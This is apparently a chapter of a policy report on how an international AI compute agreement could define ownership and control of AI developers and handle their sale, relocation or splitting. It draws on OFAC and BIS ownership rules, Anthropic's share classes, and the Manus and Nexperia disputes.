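The 50 per cent threshold comes from the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs American financial sanctions and freezes the property of "blocked" persons. OFAC also freezes the property of companies that are at least half owned by blocked persons. On 13 August 2014 it reversed its policy and began adding separate owners' stakes together, as Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership* records. Since then, a company has been blocked if two blocked people own 25 per cent each.

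The Treasury rule remains in force, but the Affiliates Rule applied for only six weeks, from 29 September 2025 until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it on 10 November. The rule was to return automatically a year later. According to the National Law Review, the suspension was part of a trade truce in which China suspended new export controls on rare earth minerals. When the two governments extended the truce, the Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the return to 10 January 2027, which was still the date as of early December 2026. A compute agreement therefore needs an ownership test in its own text, because a government can trade away a national rule in a negotiation about something else.

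### Working the arithmetic

One of the Bureau's examples shows how the rule applies through a chain of ownership. Company A owns 35 per cent of Company C, and Company B owns 15 per cent. Both owners are listed and together they hold 50 per cent, so the rule covers Company C. Company C owns 50 per cent of Company D. The rule counts that whole stake as restricted, so it covers Company D as well.

The two listed companies' combined economic share of Company D is 25 per cent, or half of a half, of which 17.5 points belong to Company A and 7.5 to Company B. Kharon describes the calculation as resetting at each level. If Company D owned half of another company, the rule would cover that company too, although the listed owners' economic share of it would be only 12.5 per cent.

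Suppose that Company C has 100 shares and issues one more to an outside investor. Companies A and B together still hold 50 shares, but that is now only about 49.5 per cent of the total. Company C therefore falls outside the rule, and so does Company D, because Company C's stake in it no longer counts. The listed owners have sold nothing, and their economic share of Company D has dropped by a quarter of a percentage point.

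The table applies the same method to some other chains.

| Who owns what | Listed owners' economic share of D | Does the rule cover D? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B together hold 50% of C, which holds 50% of D | 25% | Yes |
| The same chain after C issues one new share | 24.8% | No |
| A holds 49% of C, which holds all of D | 49% | No |
| A holds 50% of C and 10% of D, and C holds 40% of D | 30% | Yes |
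| A holds 25% of each of two companies that own D equally | 25% | No |

In the third row, the rule covers neither Company C nor Company D, even though Company A is entitled to nearly half of Company D's profits and may well run Company C if the other shareholders are scattered. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, will generally multiply stakes down the chain to measure indirect ownership, with separate provisions for control. Multiplication is a good measure of who receives the money, but the American method better reflects who gives the orders, because whoever controls Company C votes all of its shares in Company D. Who gives the orders is what matters for a compute cap, so the American method is the better starting point, although it can mislead when owners such as Companies A and B do not act together.

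A drafter can deal with the extra share by making it harder to leave the rule than to enter it. A company could come under the rule at 50 per cent and leave only after a regulator had reviewed who still ran it. The Treasury did something similar with En+, a Russian energy and metals group sanctioned by name in 2018 because of its owner, Oleg Deripaska. He cut his stake from about 70 per cent to about 45 per cent. Before lifting the sanctions in January 2019, the Treasury also obtained limits on his votes, new independent directors and a promise of continuing reports.

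### Testing headquarters or actual control instead

A headquarters test avoids most of this addition. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the US data-centre rule of November 2026 applies to companies that are headquartered in certain countries or have an ultimate parent that is. Under such a test, a subsidiary in Singapore with a parent in Beijing counts as Chinese. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as looking through the direct customer.

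The drafter still has to define "parent". If it means a majority owner, the headquarters test has the same abrupt cutoff at 50 per cent. A young company can also move its headquarters quite cheaply, as Manus did when it left China for Singapore in 2025. The test is also blunt. The same American rule uses headquarters to decide which chip designers can be "authorized", which excludes designers based in Israel, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

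A control test depends on who can direct the company's decisions. American rules on foreign investment define control as the power to decide important matters, whether or not the holder uses it. Under these rules, that power can come from a dominant minority of the votes, board seats, proxies, special shares, contracts or informal agreements to act together, among other things. The Affiliates Rule deliberately leaves out control. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* quotes Commerce guidance confirming that the rule does not cover a company that listed parties control if they own less than half of it. Overlapping boards and similar ties only require the supplier to inquire further.

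### Developers whose owners do not control them

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, described an unusually elaborate share structure in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* sets out the five classes of share. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Strategic partners mainly get Class N shares, which carry no vote on general shareholder matters. The seven founders hold a single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters but no claim on the profits.

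Suppose a group from B bought every Class A share. It would own a very large part of the company's value and have 49.9 per cent of the general vote. The group would meet a 50 per cent test based on economic rights but not one based on votes. The safest wording applies the threshold to each separately and treats meeting either one as enough.

Even a vote-counting test would miss some changes. Each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority directs the Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. With seven founders, an outsider who secured a voting agreement with four of them would decide general shareholder votes without buying a share, and no register of owners would change.

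Despite the founders' share, an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors through its single Class T share. The trust does not manage daily operations, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. But the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, as thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* interprets the arrangement.

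Who controls Anthropic therefore depends on the decision. For a compute agreement, the relevant decisions are whether to start, stop or move a large training run and whether to hand over the weights. A board would normally have the last word on these, so on paper the trust has the strongest claim to control, subject to that override. A control test in the treaty should specify the decisions it covers. Otherwise a developer could deflect a regulator's questions about either the founders or the trust by saying that the other was in control.

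Control of Anthropic can also change without a sale. Once enough founders have left, their special share lapses and the trust's influence grows. If an agreement required a new test only when shares changed hands, this change would not trigger one, so developers should also have to report when anyone with special voting rights leaves.

The size of a stake can reveal little about who controls a developer. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation held about 26 per cent of the business and Microsoft held about 27 per cent. Only the foundation could appoint and remove all the directors, even though its stake was slightly smaller. An ownership threshold of 50 per cent would cover neither holder, and a threshold of 25 per cent would cover both.

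Convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares, create a different problem because the stake does not exist yet. After Anthropic's listing, Amazon would own 14.7 per cent and Google 13.7 per cent, according to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, a Russian report based on TechCrunch. Amazon's share could reach 23.8 per cent if it converted all its notes. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* had earlier reported a 12 per cent cap on Amazon's stake. The accounts conflict, possibly because they rely on different versions of the filing, and a regulator would have to ask the company which terms were current.

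None of these figures comes close to 50 per cent, even with the two companies added together. But a lender could hold notes convertible into a majority stake in a smaller developer and own none of it until it converted them. A drafter can handle this by calculating ownership twice, once as it stands and once as if every holder had converted. Non-voting shares can also gain votes when they are sold. Anthropic's Class N shares, for example, generally become voting Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

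Amazon also supplies much of Anthropic's computing. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036, whether or not it uses them, and Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, in instalments tied to computing capacity. Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms brought in 47 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 sales, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Yet Amazon has no vote, no board seat and no observer at board meetings.

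Whether that amounts to control is debatable. A cloud supplier may be able to delay a training run by withholding machines, but it cannot order the developer to begin one, and Anthropic also has large contracts with Google and Microsoft that it can turn to. For a compute cap, it seems better to treat such a supplier as a source of information and a possible enforcer than as an owner. That would change if the contract let the supplier choose the size or location of training runs, or take the weights if the developer missed a payment.

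When Chinese companies separate ownership from control, they are often responding to limits on foreign investment. Baidu, which develops the Ernie models, has a parent company registered in the Cayman Islands and listed abroad. Some of Baidu's Chinese internet licences belong to Beijing Baidu Netcom, a company owned almost entirely by Baidu's founder, Robin Li. The parent owns no shares in Netcom but controls it through contracts that give the parent the shareholders' votes, an option to buy the shares and most of the profit. Accountants call Netcom a variable interest entity, and Baidu includes it in its consolidated accounts.

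If the United States listed Baidu's Cayman parent, the Affiliates Rule would not automatically cover Netcom, because the parent controls Netcom through contracts instead of owning it. A control test would cover Netcom. A drafter could borrow the accounting standard, under which a company consolidates an entity if it can direct the activities that matter most to the entity's results and has a significant share of the gains or losses. A headquarters test would also cover Netcom, and more easily, since Baidu runs both companies from Beijing.

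The same headquarters test works badly for the American developers, because Anthropic and OpenAI, both headquartered in San Francisco, would count as American even if every special share passed to people in B.

### What beneficial-ownership registers can show

A beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, tightened its rules in 2022. Governments must now hold adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on beneficial owners, in a register or through an equally effective mechanism. They may set an ownership threshold of up to 25 per cent. If nobody passes the threshold or has control by other means, the company identifies a senior manager instead.

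For a large developer with many investors, the entry may therefore be the name of its chief executive, which does not help trace its investors. A register can still reveal the person behind a small company. It is likely to be most useful when a new laboratory appears in B and A's officials want to know whether the founders of an old laboratory are behind it, provided that B keeps a register and will share it.

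The United States has largely withdrawn from this approach. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report anyone who held at least 25 per cent of the company or had substantial control over it. In March 2025 the Treasury's financial-crime bureau issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States, which would include a developer incorporated in Delaware. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and they could leave out American owners.

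Companies listed on American exchanges disclose large shareholdings under securities law, generally those of 5 per cent or more of a voting class. That duty does not cover non-voting shares, so the public learns of a stake like Amazon's mainly because the developer describes it in its own filings.

All EU members keep registers that record owners of more than 25 per cent of a company and people who control it by other means. From July 2027 a holding of exactly 25 per cent will also count. Public access narrowed after November 2022, when the EU's Court of Justice struck down, on privacy grounds, the rule that opened the registers to everyone. Authorities that fight money laundering keep direct access, and journalists, campaigners and others can apply by showing a legitimate interest. A regulator of AI training doesn't obviously belong to either group, so a compute agreement should expressly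 give it access and let it share entries with its counterparts in the other parties to the agreement.

Studies of these registers give reasons for caution. The FATF reported in 2022 that about half the countries it had assessed had the necessary laws on company ownership, but only 9 per cent were applying them effectively. Britain opened its register to the public in 2016. Two years later, the campaign group Global Witness found that more than 10,000 companies had named a foreign company as their beneficial owner, which the rules seldom allowed. Some 335,000 companies declared no beneficial owner. Many of these declarations may be true, because a company with five equal shareholders has nobody above the 25 per cent threshold.

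Britain has since given its registrar powers to challenge suspicious entries and has begun to verify owners' identities. These checks will catch invented owners more readily than undisclosed agreements between real ones. A shareholder from B with a fifth of the shares and a private contract to appoint most of the directors should appear as a controller, but the register depends on the company to report this. A regulator should treat an entry as a lead to check against the contracts, and should be able to penalise a developer if the entry is false.

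### A fixed percentage or a judgement about control

The great advantage of a fixed percentage is that thousands of people can apply it and get the same result. A chip distributor can pay a screening company to search for owners above 50 per cent, but it cannot read a customer's private shareholder agreements. Strict liability is tolerable only with such a test, because it would be harsh to punish a seller for misjudging who had influence over a foreign board. The paperwork may also be modest. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that suspending the Affiliates Rule would save 245 licence applications a year, although the estimate leaves out the work of checking customers who turn out to have no listed owner.

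The Bureau invited comments on lowering the percentage, which would cover more arrangements but still miss a trust with one share. A lower threshold would also bring in passive investors and allow a developer to have more owners, such as four in four countries at 25 per cent.

Control tests cover the trust, but they can expand without an obvious limit. British sanctions extend to companies that a sanctioned person controls, and in *Mints* (2023) the Court of Appeal observed that, if the test is read literally, President Putin might control everything in Russia. The next month, a High Court judge held in *Litasco* that control meant existing influence over a company's affairs, and that a president's power to take the company over in future was not enough. A compute agreement would immediately raise the same question, because the US and Chinese governments both have wide powers over companies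 on their territory. Only the narrower reading is workable, because the broader one would treat every company in a non-party state as controlled by its government.

Chip suppliers deal with thousands of customers, but few organisations can train a model near the largest scale, and a regulator could read the governing documents of every one of them. So it makes sense for suppliers to apply the percentage test and regulators the control test. A supplier would have to refuse a sale or seek a licence at 50 per cent, and would also check a published list of companies that regulators had found to be under restricted control. The American committee's power to name companies below that threshold already works roughly like this.

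Developers would have to report every holder above a much lower threshold, perhaps 10 per cent, and any right to appoint directors, convert debt into shares or direct training. The regulator would have a fixed time to decide who controlled the company and would publish its reasons so that developers could predict later decisions. Two parties to the treaty might still reach different conclusions about the same developer, but if the treaty requires only one link, one finding of control would keep the ban in force.

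## Handling a sale, move or split of a developer

The result of a control test can become outdated when a developer changes owner, country or staff. The regulator needs to hear about these changes before they happen because some are almost impossible to reverse. Even if a court orders a buyer to return shares, it cannot be sure that every copy of a model's weights has been deleted. Governments already review foreign takeovers in advance, and a compute agreement could adapt their procedures. Governments have also tried to undo or override changes of control afterwards, most recently in disputes over the AI company Manus and the chipmaker Nexperia.

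### Notice, waiting period and review

The seller and the buyer would first notify the regulator, perhaps 90 days before the planned completion date. In the notice, they would trace the buyer's ownership, attach any side agreements, and state where the weights, chips and senior researchers would be after the deal. If both companies signed it, the regulator could penalise either one for a false statement, which would be useful when the other was about to leave its reach.

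The two companies in a deal could not complete it until a waiting period had ended. American merger law has worked this way since the 1970s, usually requiring companies to report a planned large acquisition and wait 30 days. For an AI developer, the waiting period also has to apply to transfers of weights, code and staff.

The review can be narrower than the usual national security inquiry. The regulator needs to know whether, after the deal, at least one party to the agreement could still inspect the business's computers, stop an oversized run and collect a fine. A sale between two owners in state A will seldom change that, so the regulator could clear it within a month. A sale to a group from non-party B might take four or five months. If the regulator misses the deadline, an ordinary sale of shares could go ahead, but a transfer of weights or training to a non-party should need express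 approval, because nobody can correct a mistaken transfer afterwards.

The regulator could also approve a deal with conditions. It might require the buyer to keep the weights and the main computing clusters in a party state, leave training decisions to managers who live there, and pay for an independent monitor. The sale contract should make the regulator's approval a condition of closing. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis of the Manus case, describes how well such a clause worked in 2001, when the European Commission prohibited a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell. The US authorities had asked only for limited changes, but the merger agreement required European approval. The companies therefore abandoned the deal worldwide, and European officials did not have to enforce anything in the United States.

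If the companies complete the deal without clearance, national law could suspend the new owner's voting rights, transfer them to a court-appointed administrator and require a sale. The regulator can try to undo the deal or to reorganise the business where it is. The United States chose reorganisation for TikTok, whose American business passed in January 2026 to a joint venture majority-owned by US investors, with the Chinese group ByteDance keeping 19.9 per cent. Chambers considers undoing a deal far harder than reorganising the business. Reorganisation also suits a compute agreement because it works even if the former owner does not want the company back.

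### Events that should trigger a review

A rule triggered only by the sale of shares would miss most of the ways a developer could be sold, moved or split. The table lists a suggested trigger for each. The numbers are illustrative, and a drafter would want to test them against real companies.

| Event | When the developer must give notice |
|---|---|
| Sale of shares | An investor will pass 10 per cent of the votes or of the economic rights, with a full review at 25 and 50 per cent |
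| Change of control without a sale | Anyone will gain or lose the right to appoint directors or to direct training |
| Reincorporation or new headquarters | The board proposes the move, before it files any papers abroad |
| Sale or licence of weights | Anyone outside the company will receive a usable copy of a model trained with at least a tenth of the permitted maximum |
| Spin-off or group hire | One new employer will take on ten or more technical staff, or a fifth of the training team, within a year |
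| Computing abroad | A contract will provide enough capacity to reach the compute threshold within six months |

The rule on transferring model weights has to apply from a threshold below the compute cap, because a buyer can take a model trained lawfully in country A and train it further in country B, where nobody would stop the buyer from exceeding the cap. The rule should cover licences and loans as well as sales, since a lender may take the weights if the developer fails to repay. It should also cover publishing weights on the internet, which makes them available to everyone, including developers in countries that haven't joined the agreement.

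Group hires are harder to handle. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an American AI company, and paid to license its models. Britain's competition authority decided that this amounted to a merger it could review, and then cleared it. A compute regulator could apply the same reasoning and treat the transfer of a team, together with its know-how and a licence to its former employer's code, as the transfer of a business.

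The duty to report should fall on the two employers. Individual researchers are free to resign, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to leave any country, with limited exceptions. State A has better grounds to stop emigrating researchers from taking code and weights, or to stop its own investors from funding those researchers, than to stop the researchers from leaving.

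### Investment screening and export licensing in the United States and China

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. Since 2018 it has also covered some minority investments in businesses with critical technology or sensitive data, according to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026). The committee has 45 days for a first review and usually another 45 for an investigation, after which the President has 15 days to decide. Many filings are voluntary, but the committee can examine a deal that nobody filed, even years later. For example, ByteDance bought the American app Musical.ly in 2017 and was ordered in August 2020 to give up TikTok's US business.

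China's system, in force since 2021, is broadly similar. A foreign investor must file before taking control of a business in listed sectors, including key technologies and important internet services. The review has up to three stages, of 15, 30 and 60 business days, or about five months in total. Officials can clear the investment, attach conditions or prohibit it. According to Zhou, control includes the ability to materially influence a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. A contract can therefore count as control even if the investor holds no shares, which is close to what a compute agreement needs.

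The procedures differ in how much a company can contest. Companies cannot appeal a Chinese security review decision to a court or a higher authority, although the rules let them consult officials and change their plans beforehand. In the United States, ByteDance challenged the law requiring TikTok's sale up to the Supreme Court, which ruled against the company in January 2025 and published its reasons.

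Both systems review foreign investment coming into the country. If an American developer opens a laboratory in B, or its researchers resign and found a company there, CFIUS has nothing to review because no foreigner has bought an American business. A separate US rule covers part of this gap by restricting American investors. Since January 2025, it has barred them from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and required them to report investments in those that develop systems trained with more than 10²³. It is one of the few rules anywhere that regulate investment according to training compute.

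Export licensing can cover model weights and know-how that leave a country without a sale of shares. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, so licensing could apply to a team's work before the team emigrates. But licensing covers only technology that the law lists. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. China's catalogue of restricted technologies has an AI entry, but Chambers points out that its controls on speech and interaction technology apply only to systems designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages.

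Screening officials ask whether a deal harms their own country. A state might therefore approve the sale of a developer to an ally that has not joined the compute agreement, or refuse a sale to another party to the agreement for commercial reasons. The agreement would have to make loss of supervision a separate ground for refusal and require each party to apply it.

### Manus and the order to undo a completed sale

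Manus, an AI agent that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, started in China. Its founder, Xiao Hong, had earlier built a software company in Wuhan. Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in April 2022, developed the first version of Manus, and a Singapore company was set up around 2023. Manus launched in March 2025, and the American venture capital firm Benchmark soon led a $75 million investment. In mid-2025, the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore.

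On 29 December 2025, Manus announced it was joining Meta. The companies never published a price, but press reports put it at about $2 billion, or somewhat more. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China, according to the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The purchase closed almost immediately. Caixin Global's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports that on 8 January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it and other departments would check the deal against the rules on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment.

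In March the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, called Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao to Beijing. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that officials questioned the two men about foreign-investment rules and told them they could not leave the country. The Wall Street Journal, however, described the travel instruction as guidance and not a formal exit ban. The Commerce Ministry said in April that it was not aware of the matter.

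On 27 April, the commission's security review office prohibited foreign investment in the "Manus acquisition project" and told the parties to revoke the deal. The single sentence reproduced in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) gave no reasons and did not name Meta. The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, reports that Meta had several weeks to restore the Chinese assets and remove transferred data and technology from its systems, or risk penalties. By then Meta had built the technology into its own systems, and Benchmark and the other investors had received their money.

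Meta said the purchase had complied with the law, but carried out the order. In June it cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to stop using its tools, while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. Reuters' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* relayed a later report that early backers, including the Chinese group Tencent, would buy Manus back for the original $2 billion, without Benchmark taking part.

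On 11 August Manus told users that it was separating from Meta. Some of them would lose data created since 29 December unless they backed it up. Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* reports that the company resumed independent operations on 1 September. Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026), citing the news agency AFP, reports that founders and investors had bought the company back. In October Manus's parent raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars.

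China's stated legal basis was thin. The decision cited only laws and regulations on the security review of foreign investment, although the buyer was American and the company it bought was Singaporean. Chambers offers a plausible explanation of how they could apply. Chinese law covers foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" in China, and the word "project" may have allowed officials to treat the Beijing research, the move and the Singapore company as one continuing business. The published decision does not cite the export and data rules that the Commerce Ministry had mentioned in January. Zhou thinks concern about technology and data probably contributed, but this is also an inference.

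China's practical leverage was much stronger. Its officials had the founders in Beijing for questioning, though they could not seize shares in Singapore or search Meta's servers in California. Several of the early investors do much of their business in China and would hardly want to defy its government. According to The Decoder, those investors planned to cooperate. Meta also sells a great deal of advertising to Chinese exporters. No public evidence shows which of these pressures mattered most. Beijing would have had less leverage if the founders had stayed in Singapore and all the investors had been American.

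The Manus case did not test a compute treaty, because Manus built agents that ran largely on models other companies had trained. No training run or threshold was in dispute, and China acted to keep a business away from a rival. The sum was also small for Meta, which would probably have fought harder for a frontier developer. The case is better evidence about timing. China intervened after the sale closed, and more than four months passed between its order and Manus's return to independence. By then Meta's engineers had been able to study the technology, and reversing the sale could not erase anything they had learned.

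### Nexperia and the limits of taking over a headquarters

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands and owned since 2019 by the Chinese technology group Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips that car manufacturers use in large numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law that no government had used since 1952. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) accuses the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly moving assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions. Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order* reports that the order also froze changes to assets, intellectual property, business and staff for a year.

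A court acted separately, at the request of members of Nexperia's board. On 7 October the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears company disputes, suspended Zhang, appointed a director with the deciding vote, and transferred all but one of the shares to a trustee.

China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's plants in China. Honda and other carmakers had to halt some production, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Beijing lifted the block after Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order after seven weeks. The court's measures stayed in place, and in February 2026 the judges upheld Zhang's suspension and ordered a formal investigation. The court's measures lasted longer than an order the minister could give up in a negotiation,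 so a compute agreement could also use courts to make its remedies last.

The Dutch measures determined who ran Nexperia in Nijmegen, but they did not restore its authority over the Chinese plants. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the court-appointed officials considered those plants to be under Wingtech's control. By then, Nexperia was adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace them.

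Chinese and Dutch courts each protected their own side's part of Nexperia. In August a Chinese court froze Nexperia's shares in five Chinese subsidiaries. On 2 November a court in The Hague barred Nexperia's Chinese arm from using a Chinese judgment to limit Nexperia's intellectual property rights, though the order applied only within the EU, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). The same day, a court in Dongguan, China, barred six respondents from selling shares in Nexperia or disposing of specified patents and other assets, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*.

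Nine days later the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan. Most of the duties the court imposed carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no effect in China. Because the two sides are claiming billions over the business, Wingtech may decide that paying the fines costs less than obeying. People who carry out one state's orders can also face claims in the other. In May Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan, about €1 billion, under China's anti-sanctions law, which is similar to the blocking statutes discussed later. Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026) describes the claim.

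Suppose a developer has its laboratory in country A and its largest cluster in country B. Country A could remove the owner and replace the board but still be unable to switch off the cluster, where local managers with a copy of the weights could continue training. Conditions on where the weights and chips are located will therefore protect a compute limit better than conditions on who holds voting rights in the developer.

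Wingtech says the officials proposed letting it keep Nexperia's Chinese companies and giving outside investors control of the rest. The officials deny that they are trying to divide Nexperia. If an AI developer were split in this way, each side could keep a full copy of the model, whereas each side of a split chipmaker gets only some of the factories.

### Making duties follow the business

When a buyer acquires all the shares in a company, the company keeps its legal duties, but a buyer that acquires only the weights, code and staff ordinarily does not take on those duties. American courts make exceptions, for example when the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller or the sale is a fraud on creditors, but applying them requires a lawsuit after the sale. A treaty clause could instead treat whoever acquires the model, or most of the team that built it, as the developer from the day of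 the transfer.

EU competition law partly does this without a special clause. In *Skanska* (2019), the Court of Justice held companies liable for damage caused by a Finnish asphalt cartel because they had taken over the cartel members' businesses and then dissolved the members. The Court looked at whether the same economic activity had continued under a different company. The Court also presumes that a parent directs a subsidiary it wholly owns, which lets the Commission fine the two together.

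American AI statutes contain parts of such a rule, but none contains all of it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its stricter duties apply if a frontier developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, so a group cannot avoid them by dividing its income among subsidiaries. But the act does not make affiliates liable for one another's violations, and it has no clause on successors. On a plain reading, a company that only bought and ran a finished model would not become a frontier developer, because it would not have trained the model.

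The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 came closer. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a model and kept none, the recipient became the developer and took on its duties. New York has since rewritten much of the act along Californian lines, so a drafter should work from the 2025 text. That text needs repair, because a seller that kept one minor right would remain the developer and the buyer holding the weights would have no duties. It would be safer to bind everyone who receives a usable copy of the model, and to release the seller only when the regulator confirms that the recipient has accepted the duties.

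The strongest wording on affiliates is in SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit or avoid liability, and if that structure frustrated a court order or the recovery of penalties or damages. It would also have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to its users.

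An intent to avoid the cap is hard to prove, since almost any restructuring also has a tax or financing reason. A compute agreement could presume that intent when a developer moves its assets within, say, two years of planning a run near the cap, and let the company show otherwise. Joint liability regardless of intent would be simpler, but it could fall on a food company that happened to be owned by the same investment fund as the developer. Limiting liability to affiliates that directed, financed or supplied the run would avoid this. Whether to add up the compute of several affiliates' runs is a separate question.

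These clauses bind only companies that some party can reach. Before it clears a sale to a buyer from B, the regulator can ask the buyer to sign an undertaking to respect the cap throughout its group, accept the authority of A's courts and keep an agent in A to receive legal papers. CFIUS uses agreements of this kind, and in 2024 it announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for breaking one that the company had signed when it merged with Sprint. CFIUS had little trouble collecting because T-Mobile's customers and network were in the United States, but a buyer with no business or assets left in A could ignore such a penalty.

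A security deposit deals with that risk by taking the money in advance. The buyer would pay cash into an account in A, or provide a bank guarantee, and would lose it if any company in its group trained above the limit. Mining regulators have long required similar bonds to pay for restoring the land. The deposit has to exceed what the buyer could gain by cheating, but a sum that deters a large group might prevent the sale of any small developer. No realistic deposit would be enough for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the regulator would do better to require that the chips and the only complete copy of the weights stay in a party state.

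### Duties of a state that withdraws

All these measures depend on state A remaining in the agreement. If A withdraws, every developer on its territory leaves the agreement too, and no buyer or regulator has to approve the change. Under the NPT, a state can withdraw on three months' notice if it considers that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

Scher and colleagues propose a 12-month withdrawal period for a state leaving the treaty. During that period, the state would have to help the treaty's inspectors confirm that it would be unable to train or run dangerous AI systems after it left. It would also have to move its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to places the other parties approved, or make them permanently unusable. The remaining parties could still take protective action against it later if they had credible evidence that it was working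 towards superintelligence.

A government that leaves to build more powerful models is unlikely to destroy its chips first. The duty to do so is still useful, because a state that refuses is breaking a treaty that still binds it, and the other states learn of its intentions up to a year early. They could use that time to stop chip deliveries and call in undertakings. The draft would need some additions for developers. From the day of the notice, regulators elsewhere should refuse to clear transfers of weights, chips or teams to the departing state. Undertakings and deposits should also continue after withdrawal, under contracts governed by the law of a state that remains in the treaty.

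### Investors' claims for compensation

A state that blocks a sale or removes an owner may have to pay compensation. Thousands of investment treaties, most of them between two countries, let foreign investors take a government to international arbitration for expropriating their investment or treating it unfairly. NL Times' *Chinese owner of Nexperia demands $8 billion from Netherlands over government takeover* (2026) reports that Wingtech will bring such a claim, for more than $8 billion, under the treaty between China and the Netherlands. Wingtech gave formal notice on 15 October 2025, which opened a six-month period for a settlement.

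Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold* assessed Wingtech's claim in its early stages and considered the expropriation argument doubtful, because the Dutch minister had not yet blocked or reversed any decision. Replacing a company's managers can amount to expropriation even if the shares don't change hands, but the investor must show that it has lost substantially all real control. Wingtech could also argue that the government treated it unfairly by stretching a law meant for war and similar emergencies. The Dutch answer is that the law was already in force when Wingtech invested, and that earlier tribunals have required something close to bad faith before treating misuse of domestic law as a breach. Legal experts quoted in Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* think full compensation is unlikely.

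The Dutch government has less protection than it might because its treaty with China has no national security exception. It could plead necessity under general international law, but it would have to show that it faced a grave and imminent peril and had no other way to meet it. China interrupted supplies even while the Dutch order was in force, which makes it harder to argue that the order was the only means available.

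A compute regulator would be in a similar position if it relied on old emergency powers. Each party should therefore pass its review law early and define its powers precisely, including those to stop a sale and appoint an administrator, so that later investors cannot say they had no warning. The agreement could also provide that good-faith measures to enforce the cap create no right to compensation. This would rule out such compensation for investors from other parties, provided that the agreement expressly overrides the parties' older investment treaties with each other. But an investor from B would keep whatever rights B's treaty with A gives it, and A would have to renegotiate that treaty or accept the risk of a claim.

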